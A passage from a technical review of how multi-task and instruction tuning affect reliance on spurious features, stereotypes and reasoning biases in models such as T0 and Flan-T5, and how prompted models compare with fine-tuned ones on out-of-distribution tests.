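The numerator minus the denominator is (2*m* − 1)(eᵇ − e⁻ᵇ). This is zero for every *b* only if *m* = 0.5, so the second feature has no effect only when the labels are unrelated. At *m* = 1 the log-odds are 2*a* + 2*b*, so both features count equally. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their proof, although the signs in its last formulas are reversed.

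Suppose *m* = 0.9, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = −1. Task A's own feature gives log-odds of 0.4, or a 60 percent probability of +1. The other feature, which is irrelevant to task A, contributes about −1.4. This lowers the total to about −1.0 and the probability to 27 percent, so the prediction flips from +1 to −1.

Using *b* improves accuracy while the correlation lasts. In this example, a classifier that uses only *a* is right 84.1 percent of the time, and the best classifier for *m* = 0.9 is right 88.8 percent of the time. If the labels later agree only half the time, the second classifier's accuracy falls to 78.3 percent, and if they agree in just 10 percent of cases, it falls to 67.7 percent. The two classifiers are equally accurate when the labels agree in about 72 percent of cases, so the correlation can weaken considerably before the spurious feature does any harm.

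Hu and colleagues add that a model trained on limited data will give the second feature some weight even at *m* = 0.5. In 100 examples, two unrelated labels can easily agree 40 or 60 times by chance, and a model can't distinguish this from a real correlation. Training on more tasks introduces more features that can match a label by chance.

### Does the argument distinguish the two ways of training?

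The derivation does not depend on how the classifier was trained. Deleting B's labels from the dataset leaves the inputs and A's labels unchanged, so the best classifier for task A is the same and still uses *b*. Hu and colleagues derive a difference between single-task and multi-task training by assuming that single-task data contain no correlation between A's label and *b*. That may be true if someone collects A's data separately, but not if both kinds of training use the same pictures of cows.

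*Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) describes nearly the same problem and provides evidence that single-task models have it too. In the paper's example, the season influences whether people wear hats and scarves, so a model might use a scarf as evidence of a hat. The paper's correction, which requires no retraining, predicts both labels together and subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of that pair's frequency in training. In the worked example above, applying the full correction exactly would remove the influence of *b* and restore the prediction of +1.

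Makino and colleagues tested the correction on photographs of people and of indoor scenes, reweighting the test data to change how the labels were correlated. The correction improved accuracy more as the correlations moved further from those in training. The pattern was much the same for networks that shared weights and for pairs of networks trained separately, one per task, so the separately trained networks had also picked up the correlation. These gains are a best case because the researchers assumed that the user knows the right strength of correction for the new data.

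Any difference between multi-task and single-task training has to come from what real networks learn, which may not be the best possible classifier. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that deep networks deviate from the statistically optimal classifier in the features they use. Whether a network uses a feature depends on how available the feature is as well as how well it predicts the label, and availability can matter more. A second task could make a feature more available. Training a network only to recognize cows puts little pressure on it to represent the background, but training it to classify scenes as well requires it to represent the background.

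### Experiments with known spurious features

Hu and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets where they knew which features belonged to each task. Multi-SEM has two binary labels, each with its own Gaussian features, and the probability that the labels agree differs between training and test. Multi-MNIST shows two handwritten digits side by side, and each task is to name one of them. No pair of digits in the training set occurs in the test set. For example, if a model learned in training that a 3 on the left often comes with a 7 on the right, it will be wrong whenever it uses that pattern in the test.

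To estimate how much a model uses each feature, the researchers calculated the gradient, which is how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in that feature. They then calculated the share of the total gradient that came from features irrelevant to the task.

| Dataset and measure | Single-task | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM, gradient on irrelevant features | 0.128 | 0.246 |
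| Multi-SEM, validation accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 |
| Multi-MNIST, gradient on irrelevant features | 0.261 | 0.328 |
| Multi-MNIST, validation accuracy | 0.874 | 0.846 |

The multi-task models responded more to irrelevant features than the single-task models did, and were 2.4 and 2.8 points less accurate. They had learned the tasks, since their training accuracy was slightly higher (0.936 against 0.931 on Multi-SEM, and 0.987 against 0.981 on Multi-MNIST). The single-task models also used irrelevant features, as the derivation predicts.

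These results are evidence that multi-task training can increase reliance on spurious features, but the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, not how much accuracy depends on a feature. The table also doesn't report how much results vary across training runs. Finally, the label correlations were chosen to change sharply, which makes the setting unusually hard for a model that uses them.

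Multi-task training's accuracy disadvantage grew from 2.8 to 7.8 points as the number of tasks rose from two to eight. With eight tasks, the irrelevant share of the gradient was 0.594 for multi-task training and 0.435 for single-task training. Hu and colleagues attribute these figures to Multi-SEM, but the values for two tasks are identical to those they give elsewhere for Multi-MNIST, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

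### A proposed remedy

To reduce the problem, Hu and colleagues split the shared network into modules and penalized correlations between the modules' outputs. Each task learns weights for the modules, and training encourages it to use only a few. They also added a penalty for when a module's usefulness to a task differs between the training and validation data, because a module that helps in only one of them may contain a spurious feature.

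One case comes from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings in which each genre is a separate task. For children's films, the ordinary multi-task model used a module that responded to the title words "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest that this happened because "club" occurs in some children's titles and often appears with those words in crime and war films. With the remedy, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle".

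Across five datasets, the remedy improved results by 5.5 percent on average over ordinary multi-task training. Some of this gain may not come from removing spurious features. The gain was still 3.0 percent without the penalty for differences between training and validation data, and two existing methods for reducing conflicts between tasks during training each improved results by 3.5 percent.

The same comparison shows how much the harm depends on the data. Single-task training beat ordinary multi-task training by 3.3 percent on Multi-MNIST and by 0.2 percent on MovieLens, but did worse by 2.4 to 12.2 percent on the other three datasets, which contain street and indoor scenes. The test data in those three came from different cities, buildings or types of scene than the training data. Even so, whatever harm the extra features caused was smaller than the benefit of learning the tasks together.

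### Changing how strongly a model represents a feature

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays, and added a second task of predicting the patient's age. They strengthened or reversed the training signal from the age task to produce networks that encoded different amounts of information about age. They then checked whether error rates varied more with patients' age in the networks that encoded more of this information.

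They used three versions of the training data:

- In the original data, patients with effusion were about 3 years older on average than those without. Networks that represented age more accurately were slightly less fair (a rank correlation of −0.22 between the error in predicting age and unfairness).
- In a version with an age difference of 11 years, the relationship was much stronger, at −0.67.
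- In a version with matched ages, there was no significant relationship (0.12).

This agrees with the derivation, in which the second feature matters only if the labels are correlated. Among networks with similar information about age, performance changed by an average of 47 percent per decade of patient age after training on the biased data, but only 1.6 percent after training on the balanced data. Representing a feature is therefore harmless unless the feature also helps predict the labels in the training data.

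Even when an attribute correlates with the label, representing it more strongly does not always make a model less fair. In the data for one skin-disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model represented age strongly, but changing how strongly it did so had no significant effect on fairness.

The X-ray results are weaker evidence that multi-task training is worse than single-task training. The correlations include networks trained to suppress information about age, which ordinary multi-task training would not do. On the original data, networks with extra information about age were about as accurate and fair as the single-task ones. The single-task networks had also learned something about age without being trained to, and learned more on the biased data. Adding a second task that requires a feature may change little if the network can already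 detect that feature easily.

### Worst-group accuracy

Kulkarni and colleagues measured accuracy on the group of examples that a model handles worst. For MNLI, they formed six groups based on which of the three labels an example has and whether it contains negation words. A model that relies on negation words to predict the label will do badly on entailments that contain them.

Their extra task, reconstructing hidden parts of the input, has no second set of labels that could be correlated with the first, unlike the cases above. They give a theoretical reason to expect it to help. Models tend to prefer a spurious feature when it varies less than the genuine feature among examples with the same label, because it then looks more reliable. Reconstruction from noisy data instead favors features that vary more. In their artificial example, the variances are 0.1 for the spurious feature and 0.6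 for the genuine one, and the best reconstruction weights are 0.52 and 0.62, respectively.

The benefit appeared only with a limit on the size of the shared layer's weights, which forced the two features to compete. Under that limit, adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy from 64 to 94 percent. Under a much looser limit, adding reconstruction lowered it from 48 percent to zero.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on real data for single-task training, reconstruction with the penalty on large values in the shared layer, and group DRO, which uses group labels in training to improve the worst group directly. All three methods used group labels in the validation data to select the final model.

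| Dataset | Single-task | Reconstruction and penalty | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 67.6 | 69.7 | 78.0 |
| Civilcomments (toxic comments) | 61.3 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 85.4 | 87.5 | 93.9 |

For MNLI and Civilcomments, Kulkarni and colleagues took the single-task and group DRO results from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gains. On Waterbirds, where they ran all the methods themselves, the penalty without reconstruction accounted for 1.0 of the 2.1-point gain. When group labels are available, training on them directly is clearly better for MNLI and Waterbirds.

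The choice of extra task also matters. On a small sample of the toxic comments, without group labels, replacing hidden-word prediction with left-to-right word prediction gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.9 percent, slightly below the 51.6 percent from single-task training. Pretraining was necessary too. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of only 4.5 percent, and adding reconstruction and the penalty lowered it to 1.7 percent.

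Evidence on robustness to damaged images is no more decisive: *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* found only "light evidence" that more tasks helped.

### Whether the mechanism applies to T0 and Flan-T5

In Hu and colleagues' two artificial datasets, every input had a label for every task. In T0's training data, by contrast, each prompted example has one input and one target text, according to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. A film review in the mixture normally has a sentiment label but no paraphrase label, so the model has no direct correlation between the two tasks' labels to learn.

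The mechanism could still operate in a weaker form, because the derivation only requires feature *b* to be correlated with A's label in A's own data. For example, negation often occurs with contradiction in MNLI, and sentiment models need to detect negation to distinguish "good" from "not good". Training on sentiment could make negation easier for a model to detect and therefore easier to misuse on MNLI. But negation is already a spurious feature of MNLI, and a pretrained model can probably detect it well without training on either task.

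Some of T0's templates reverse a task, which brings them closer to the original setting because the same text then occurs with different targets. But these targets are parts of a single example, and the correct relation between them doesn't change across datasets as the relation between cows and pastures does.

T0 and Flan-T5 also use one decoder for every task instead of separate output layers, but this may matter little. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) found in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* that conflict between tasks and the effect of one task on another were "surprisingly constant across architectures". This is only indirect evidence, because a model can learn spurious features without any such conflict, as the high training accuracies on Multi-MNIST show.

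The mechanism might explain T0's gap of 4.3 points on shared words in SQuAD, since paraphrase identification requires a model to compare the words of two texts, and T0 could have carried this over to matching questions with passages. But Flan-T5 trained on the same paraphrase datasets, and its gap was only 0.3 points. Paraphrase training is not enough to produce the gap, although Flan-T5 also trained on SQuAD, which may have corrected a reliance on shared words that T0 kept. Retraining T0 without the paraphrase datasets and measuring the gap again would test whether they contributed to it.

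## Stereotypes in T0 and reasoning biases in Flan-T5

A social stereotype can also be a spurious feature. Suppose a passage mentions a man and a woman at an academic conference but doesn't say what they do there. The question "Who is the researcher?" then has no answer, and a model that answers "the man" is relying on a stereotype. Believability can similarly mislead a model in logical reasoning, because a conclusion can be true without following from the premises.

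Two studies tested T0 and Flan-T5 for stereotypes and reasoning biases. T0 gave more stereotyped answers in question answering, a task it was trained on, than in inference problems with the same content. When judging logical arguments, Flan-T5 relied on believability much more than T5 without instruction tuning did. Neither study included a model fine-tuned on a single task, so they don't show whether such a model would have done better.

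### The same content in two forms

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*, Akyürek, Paik and colleagues (2022) tested T0++, the T0 variant trained on the most datasets. T0++ had been trained on question answering but not on inference, so they could compare a familiar task format with an unfamiliar one.

The researchers wrote a dataset called BBNLI, with 3,642 premise-hypothesis pairs, to test for 16 stereotypes about gender, race and religion. The premises come from news websites and other public sources. Each stereotyped hypothesis makes a claim that its premise neither supports nor contradicts, so the right answer is always "neutral". For example, one premise states that men outnumber women in many surgical specialties, and its hypothesis is that most patients will probably prefer male surgeons. Each pair also has an opposite version with the two groups swapped.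 For the question form, they turned each hypothesis into a question and asked for "yes, no, or maybe".

They measured stereotyping with a bias score:

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / definite answers − 1)

Definite answers are those other than "neutral" or "maybe". A stereotyped answer accepts the stereotype or rejects its opposite. The score ranges from −100 to 100 and is zero if stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers are equally common. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are neutral and 540 are stereotyped. Then 60 percent of its 900 definite answers are stereotyped, and the score is 100 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 18.

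The researchers also used *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a set of more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions, each about two people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The other version adds the missing facts. For the inference form, Akyürek and colleagues turned each possible answer into a statement, such as "The woman is the researcher".

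The table gives the bias scores for T0++. The last column is for question prompts that the model had not seen in training.

| Test | Inference form | Question form | Question form, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBNLI, mean of 16 stereotypes | 6.79 | 19.41 | 19.99 |
| BBQ, ambiguous, gender | 4.49 | 43.59 | 41.67 |
| BBQ, ambiguous, race | 12.77 | 12.59 | 11.88 |
| BBQ, ambiguous, religion | 13.98 | 37.16 | 36.76 |

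T0++ almost never gave a neutral answer on BBNLI, so a score of 19.41 means that about 60 percent of its answers were stereotyped, and a score of 6.79 means about 53 percent were. The question form scored higher for 13 of the 16 stereotypes. The average difference was 12.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 across stereotypes, so it is probably not due to chance. The new prompts hardly changed the mean, which suggests that the wording of the training prompts was not the cause.

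The original T0 gave similar means, 6.67 in inference form and 17.72 in question form. Results for individual stereotypes were less stable. For the stereotype that Black people use drugs, the question form scored 21 points higher than the inference form with T0++ but 9 points lower with T0.

On ambiguous BBQ passages, which leave the model to guess, the question form had much higher stereotyping scores for gender and religion, but not for race. This pattern was weaker when the passage contained the answer. On those passages, Akyürek and colleagues also compared accuracy when the passage fit a stereotype with accuracy when it contradicted one, a measure close to Prediction bias. For religion, the gap was 7.1 points in question form and 2.2 in inference form. For gender, it was larger in inference form (2.6 points in question form and 5.1 in inference form), and for race the two forms were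 close (3.2 and 2.3).

### Possible causes of the difference

Akyürek and colleagues think T0's question-answering datasets probably contain stereotypes that the model learned to use for that kind of task. On this view, a familiar task form encourages T0 to rely on spurious correlations more than an unfamiliar one does. They suggest testing whether developers could reduce bias by leaving popular tasks such as question answering out of the training mixture and using the model zero-shot for them.

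The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. A direct test would require retraining T0 without the question-answering datasets, or at least measuring the same scores for T5+LM, the model T0's developers started from. Testing Flan-T5 would also help, because it was trained on both question answering and inference. If familiarity is the cause, its scores in the two forms should be closer together than T0's.

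The researchers also tested whether one form is harder for T0++, which might make it answer more or less at random. They wrote further hypotheses whose relation to the premise is clear. In inference form, T0++ got 63 percent of these right when the premise fit a stereotype and 58 percent when it did not. In question form, it got 58 and 53 percent. Guessing among three answers would give about 33 percent, so the model wasn't guessing in either form. If anything, the inference form was slightly easier.

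But the two forms also give the model somewhat different tasks. One of the inference prompts asks "Can we infer that" the hypothesis is true, which directs the model to the premise. In question form, the same item might ask whether men should go to work while women stay at home. A model could take that as a request for an opinion, whatever the passage contains.

The question form of BBQ also makes the model choose between two people, so even a slight preference affects the answer. In inference form, the model judges one statement at a time and can accept both "The man is the researcher" and "The woman is the researcher". Both answers are wrong if the passage is ambiguous, but they cancel out in the bias score. The same can happen on BBNLI if a model gives the same answer to a stereotype and its opposite. T0++ scored exactly 0.00 in inference form for two of the 16 stereotypes, perhaps because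 of such identical answers. A low score in inference form is therefore not good evidence that the model based its answers on the premise.

### Other tests of stereotyping

The nearest thing to a comparison with single-dataset training comes from the BBQ paper itself. Parrish and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on eight question-answering datasets, and four smaller models that they fine-tuned on one such dataset, RACE. They counted how many of each model's wrong answers to ambiguous questions were stereotyped:

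| Model | Training data | Stereotyped share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | RACE | 56% |
| RoBERTa-Large | RACE | 59% |
| DeBERTaV3-Base | RACE | 62% |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | RACE | 68% |
| UnifiedQA | eight datasets | 76–77% |

Training on more datasets didn't prevent stereotyped errors, but it may not have caused them either, because UnifiedQA is also by far the largest model. Among the models trained only on RACE, the share of errors that are stereotyped rises with model size. UnifiedQA had the highest overall accuracy, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean it gave more stereotyped answers in total.

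*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper that introduced T0, reports tests of gender bias in an appendix. The most useful one uses WinoBias, a dataset in which the model has to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Every example has a clear right answer, which fits a gender stereotype in half of the dataset and contradicts one in the other half. The difference in accuracy between the halves shows how far stereotypes mislead the model.

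The developers also used WinoBias to test versions of T0 trained with fewer prompts or with more datasets. It is one of the few tests in which the base model stays the same while the training mixture changes. The table gives average percent accuracy over six prompts for the harder of the dataset's two sentence types.

| Model | Fits stereotype | Contradicts stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 with one prompt per dataset | 73.7 | 60.5 | 13.2 |
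| T0 with about six prompts per dataset | 78.1 | 67.7 | 10.4 |
| T0 (about eight prompts per dataset) | 68.0 | 61.9 | 6.0 |
| T0+ (ten more datasets) | 66.6 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| T0++ (sixteen more datasets) | 63.8 | 55.9 | 7.9 |

Going from one prompt per dataset to about six raised accuracy both on examples that fit a stereotype and on those that contradict one. The gain was larger on the contradicting examples, so the gap narrowed. Adding prompts that reverse or otherwise change the original tasks narrowed the gap further, to 6.0 points, but only because accuracy fell more on examples that fit a stereotype (by 10 points) than on those that contradict one (by 6 points).

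Training on more datasets did not narrow the gap. The average gap was larger for T0+ and T0++ than for T0, even though T0++ had also trained on other datasets for the same task. The gaps based on medians across prompts were all between 8.8 and 9.8 points. This is evidence that a larger mixture does not by itself make a model rely less on stereotypes, although the mixtures compared are all large. The developers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right noun, so an answer that named both people would also have counted.

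T0's developers left out suspect datasets built from forums and social media, but T0++ still gave stereotyped answers. When they asked it to complete a sentence about a person's job, it gave "Architect" for a man and "Nanny" for a woman.

### Flan-T5 and three human biases

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared several models before and after instruction tuning, including the 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 and Flan-T5. They tested for three biases that psychologists have found in people:

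- The decoy effect is a change in preference between two options when someone adds a third that is clearly worse than one of them. Suppose that one phone costs $200 and has a quality rating of 60, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 80. A third phone that costs $400 and has a rating of 75 is worse than the second in both respects, so it should not affect the choice, but it tends to make people prefer the second phone.
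- The certainty effect is a preference for a guaranteed outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average. People tend to prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. If both chances become four times as high, they tend to prefer the certain $3,000 to the 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the larger prize still has the higher average value ($3,200).
- Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, from "All diamonds are gems" and "Some gems are transparent", it does not follow that some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but the premises would also be true if all the transparent gems were of other kinds.

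Only belief bias fits the strict definition of reliance on a spurious feature, because the other two tasks have no right answer. Those two tasks measure whether something that should not matter changes a model's choice.

For each bias, Itzhak and colleagues generated hundreds of prompts with the element that triggers it and a control set without that element. The bias score is the share of the first set in which the model chose the option that the bias favors, minus the same share for the control set. If the model chose that option in 90 percent of the first set and 70 percent of the control set, the score would be 0.20. The controls for belief bias use invented words, as in "All zint are thade", so that the statements are neither believable nor unbelievable. Valid and invalid arguments have separate scores.

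| Bias | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect, favoring the cheaper option | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Decoy effect, favoring the more expensive option | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The largest changes were in belief bias. Flan-T5 accepted valid arguments 50 percentage points more often when their conclusions were believable than when they used invented words. The same scores rose from 0.01 to 0.26 and from 0.05 to 0.31 when Mistral-7B was instruction-tuned, so the increase is not limited to Flan-T5. Some of the increase may reflect difficulty with invented words, since the control arguments that use them differ from the others in familiarity as well as believability.

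The results for the other two biases are less clear. T5 and Flan-T5 did not show a statistically significant difference on the certainty effect. The decoy score was negative because Flan-T5 chose the more expensive option nearly every time even without a decoy. Adding a decoy could hardly make that choice more common, and the model sometimes chose the decoy itself.

These comparisons are between an instruction-tuned model and an untuned one, so they don't show how multi-task training differs from single-task training. A T5 model fine-tuned only on an inference dataset might have just as much belief bias as Flan-T5, which was trained on several such datasets, because annotators of these datasets usually draw on everyday knowledge when they judge what follows from a sentence.

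The untuned T5 is also a weak baseline. It had learned only to fill in missing passages, and a model that can't follow a question has no consistent answers for a bias to change. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports that T5 scored 23 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 55 percent for Flan-T5. The two models' bias scores were also measured differently. T5's answer was the most probable option from a list, while Flan-T5's was read from the text it generated.

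In the GPT-3 family, belief bias rose along with accuracy on the same arguments, which also suggests that some of the increase comes from the models becoming able to do the task. The trend doesn't continue indefinitely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 newer models on arguments where logic and intuition agree and arguments where they conflict. The difference in accuracy between the two types was under 2 points for the best models and up to 46.9 points for weaker ones.

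### Pretraining or instruction data

Instruction tuning could add these biases, or it could bring out tendencies the model picked up in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues designed their 2025 follow-up to separate these two explanations. They trained two pretrained models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B, separately on two instruction datasets: Flan, which Flan-T5's developers had used, and Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant. They call this design cross-tuning. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

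To test whether biases come mainly from pretraining or from instruction data, the researchers grouped models by base model and then by instruction dataset, and compared how closely the models' scores clustered under each grouping. They used the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model is closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, and concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining.

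Pretraining mattered more than instruction data in this experiment, but 0.104 is a low score in absolute terms. Models with different bases were on average only about 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was about 4 percent.

Belief bias on valid arguments illustrates both the result and a problem with it:

| Base model | Retrained on Flan | Retrained on Tulu-2 | Original instruction-tuned model |
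|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 (Flan-T5) |
| OLMo | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.32 (trained on Tulu-2) |

The bias barely changed with the dataset but reversed sign with the base model. However, the retrained T5 had only a fifth of Flan-T5's bias, even though it learned from the same collection. To save computing time, the researchers used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a limited set of added weights. Most of Flan-T5's belief bias therefore seems to depend on its longer and fuller training, and the experiment may understate the effect of instruction tuning. The retrained T5 still reached 51 percent accuracy on MMLU, close to Flan-T5's 55 percent, which suggests that general question-answering ability does not explain all of the bias.

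The random seed had a large effect on some scores. The score for in-group bias (favoring members of one's own group) was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 in three T5 models that differed only in their seed. The stereotyping score was 0.13 in the original Flan-T5 but averaged −0.06 in the retrained versions. Findings about a single bias in a single trained model, including those for T0 and Flan-T5, could change if the model were retrained.

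More recent work also supports a role for both stages. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training. Reward models built on Llama preferred different kinds of words from those built on Gemma. More training on human preferences narrowed the difference, but some models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference examples.

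*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), by contrast, found that base models almost never change their answers to follow a misleading cue, such as an answer suggested by the user. The internal pattern linked to such changes was already present in base models, but tuning made it three to five times as strong. The paper left the Qwen family out of part of this comparison because its base model behaved unusually. Qwen's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and generate some of its pretraining data, which makes its pretraining harder to separate from instruction tuning.

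Tuning can also remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which intuitive errors common in older GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Pretraining is unlikely to explain why T0 relied more than Flan-T5 on shortcuts in SQuAD, because both models started from T5.

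## Prompted models compared with fine-tuned models

A model that works from a prompt has less opportunity to learn a dataset's accidental patterns than one fine-tuned on thousands of its examples. Two large comparisons support this idea. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) and *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found that prompted models lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones when the test data change. Neither study tested T0 or Flan-T5, and both included prompted models far larger than the fine-tuned ones. In other studies that compared the two methods on models of the same size, fine-tuning usually did as well as prompting or better.

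### RoBERTa, LLaMA and Alpaca

Weber and colleagues compared RoBERTa, LLaMA and Alpaca models. RoBERTa-Base and RoBERTa-Large were each fine-tuned on one dataset, while LLaMA and Alpaca received an instruction and about five solved examples in the prompt. LLaMA is a family of pretrained models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca consists of the same models after instruction tuning.

For each task, the researchers paired an ordinary dataset with adversarial datasets that lack its accidental patterns. They paired MNLI with HANS and with ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. They paired QQP with PAWS, and SQuAD with AdversarialQA, with Jia and Liang's dataset of misleading sentences, and with a set of questions about text from other sources.

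In the first experiment, all the training or prompt examples came from the ordinary dataset. The researchers plotted each model's score on that dataset (*x*) against its score on an adversarial one (*y*), after adjusting both for guessing. They then fitted a straight line through the origin for each task and type of model. The slope of such a line is

β = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

A slope of 1 means the models do equally well on both datasets, and a slope of 0 means nothing they learned carries over to the adversarial one. If one model scores 40 on the ordinary dataset and 30 on the adversarial one, and another scores 80 and 50, the slope is (40 × 30 + 80 × 50) / (40² + 80²) = 0.65.

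The slopes for LLaMA and Alpaca were significantly closer to 1 than those for RoBERTa, and Alpaca's were slightly closer than LLaMA's. But the prompted models were less accurate overall, and a model can have a slope near 1 without being accurate. For example, a model that scores 10 on one dataset and 9 on the other has a ratio of 0.9, even though it can hardly do the task.

A low slope could also mean that the adversarial questions are harder, especially for RoBERTa, since annotators wrote some of them to fool models of this kind. Weber and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the test questions were always adversarial and only the training or prompt examples changed. They compared each model's score after adversarial examples (*x*) with its score after ordinary ones (*y*). Test difficulty now affects both scores, so a slope below 1 has to come from the examples. Nearly all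 the slopes for the prompted models moved closer to 1, while RoBERTa still did much worse after training on ordinary data.

The researchers also found that model size explained about 20 percent of the variance in the prompted models' scores and instruction tuning about 3 percent. Whether the examples were ordinary or adversarial explained less than 0.1 percent, which was not statistically significant.

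### What a slope of 1 means

The second experiment measures how sensitive a model is to the examples in its prompt, not how much it relies on a shortcut. A model that learned the overlap rule in pretraining and applied it whatever the prompt contained would do equally badly on HANS in both conditions, so it would also have a slope of 1.

A prompted model is unlikely to learn the overlap rule from five random MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues counted only about 2,400 examples, out of 393,000 in MNLI's training set, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. A prompt with five random examples therefore has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one, while RoBERTa's fine-tuning data contained all of them.

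RoBERTa also had more opportunity than LLaMA and Alpaca to benefit from the adversarial data. It trained on a mixture that was one-fifth adversarial examples, so it could learn the templates and wording of the test set as well as unlearn a shortcut. LLaMA and Alpaca saw only about five examples. Some of RoBERTa's low slope may therefore reflect gains from adversarial training rather than harm from the ordinary data.

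Still, the examples in the prompt did affect the prompted models. In a separate experiment on ANLI, the larger models lost accuracy when all the examples had the same label or came from a different task. The wording of the instruction for the test question had the strongest influence in that experiment. Across 1,536 combinations of model and prompt, the large models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67 percent. Using prompting to avoid a dataset's accidental patterns therefore requires more care with the instruction.

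### Effective robustness in question answering

Awadalla and colleagues tested more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. They used SQuAD as the reference dataset and measured how well the models did on the other 15, which include news, Reddit posts, school examinations and medical articles. They fine-tuned some models on all of SQuAD and others on a small sample of it. They prompted others with zero, one or four solved examples.

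Among fully fine-tuned models, a higher score on SQuAD usually comes with a higher average score on the other datasets. The relationship is close to a straight line when both scores are converted to log-odds. A model can therefore do well out of distribution just because it is good at question answering in general. To separate this from robustness, the researchers used a measure called effective robustness:

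effective robustness = out-of-distribution score − score that the fine-tuned trend predicts from the model's SQuAD score

In a hypothetical example, fine-tuned models that score 80 F1 on SQuAD average 55 on the other datasets. A prompted model that also scores 80 on SQuAD but averages 61 on the others would have an effective robustness of 6 points.

Zero-shot models and models with examples in the prompt were well above the trend. Fine-tuned models followed roughly the same line whatever their architecture. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference, and neither did updating only a small share of the weights. On SearchQA, however, the only prompted models that kept their advantage were the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B.

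Prompted models lose this advantage if accuracy alone matters. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with examples in the prompt, and it did about as well on the other datasets.

Effective robustness also depends on factors other than shortcuts. A fine-tuned model learns where SQuAD's answers typically begin and end, which raises its SQuAD score but may not help on other datasets. If it doesn't help there, effective robustness falls even if the model uses no shortcut. A zero-shot model has no such advantage on SQuAD, which is as unfamiliar to it as the other datasets. High effective robustness doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the same shortcuts can work on different datasets.

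Awadalla and colleagues found high effective robustness in models that, like T0, had not trained on SQuAD. However, Mikula and colleagues found that T0 had higher Prediction bias than every model they fine-tuned on SQuAD. Nobody appears to have measured T0's effective robustness. A high value would not contradict the Prediction bias result, because effective robustness compares performance across datasets, while Prediction bias compares performance across groups of questions within SQuAD.

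### How much is due to model size

These comparisons don't separate the possible effects of model size, training on the target dataset, and instruction tuning. Size is the easiest to overlook. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan et al., 2022) compares fine-tuned models of about 350 million parameters with a version of GPT-3 about 500 times as large. GPT-3 received 16 random examples from MNLI or QQP, while the smaller models were trained on the full datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

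| Test set | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |

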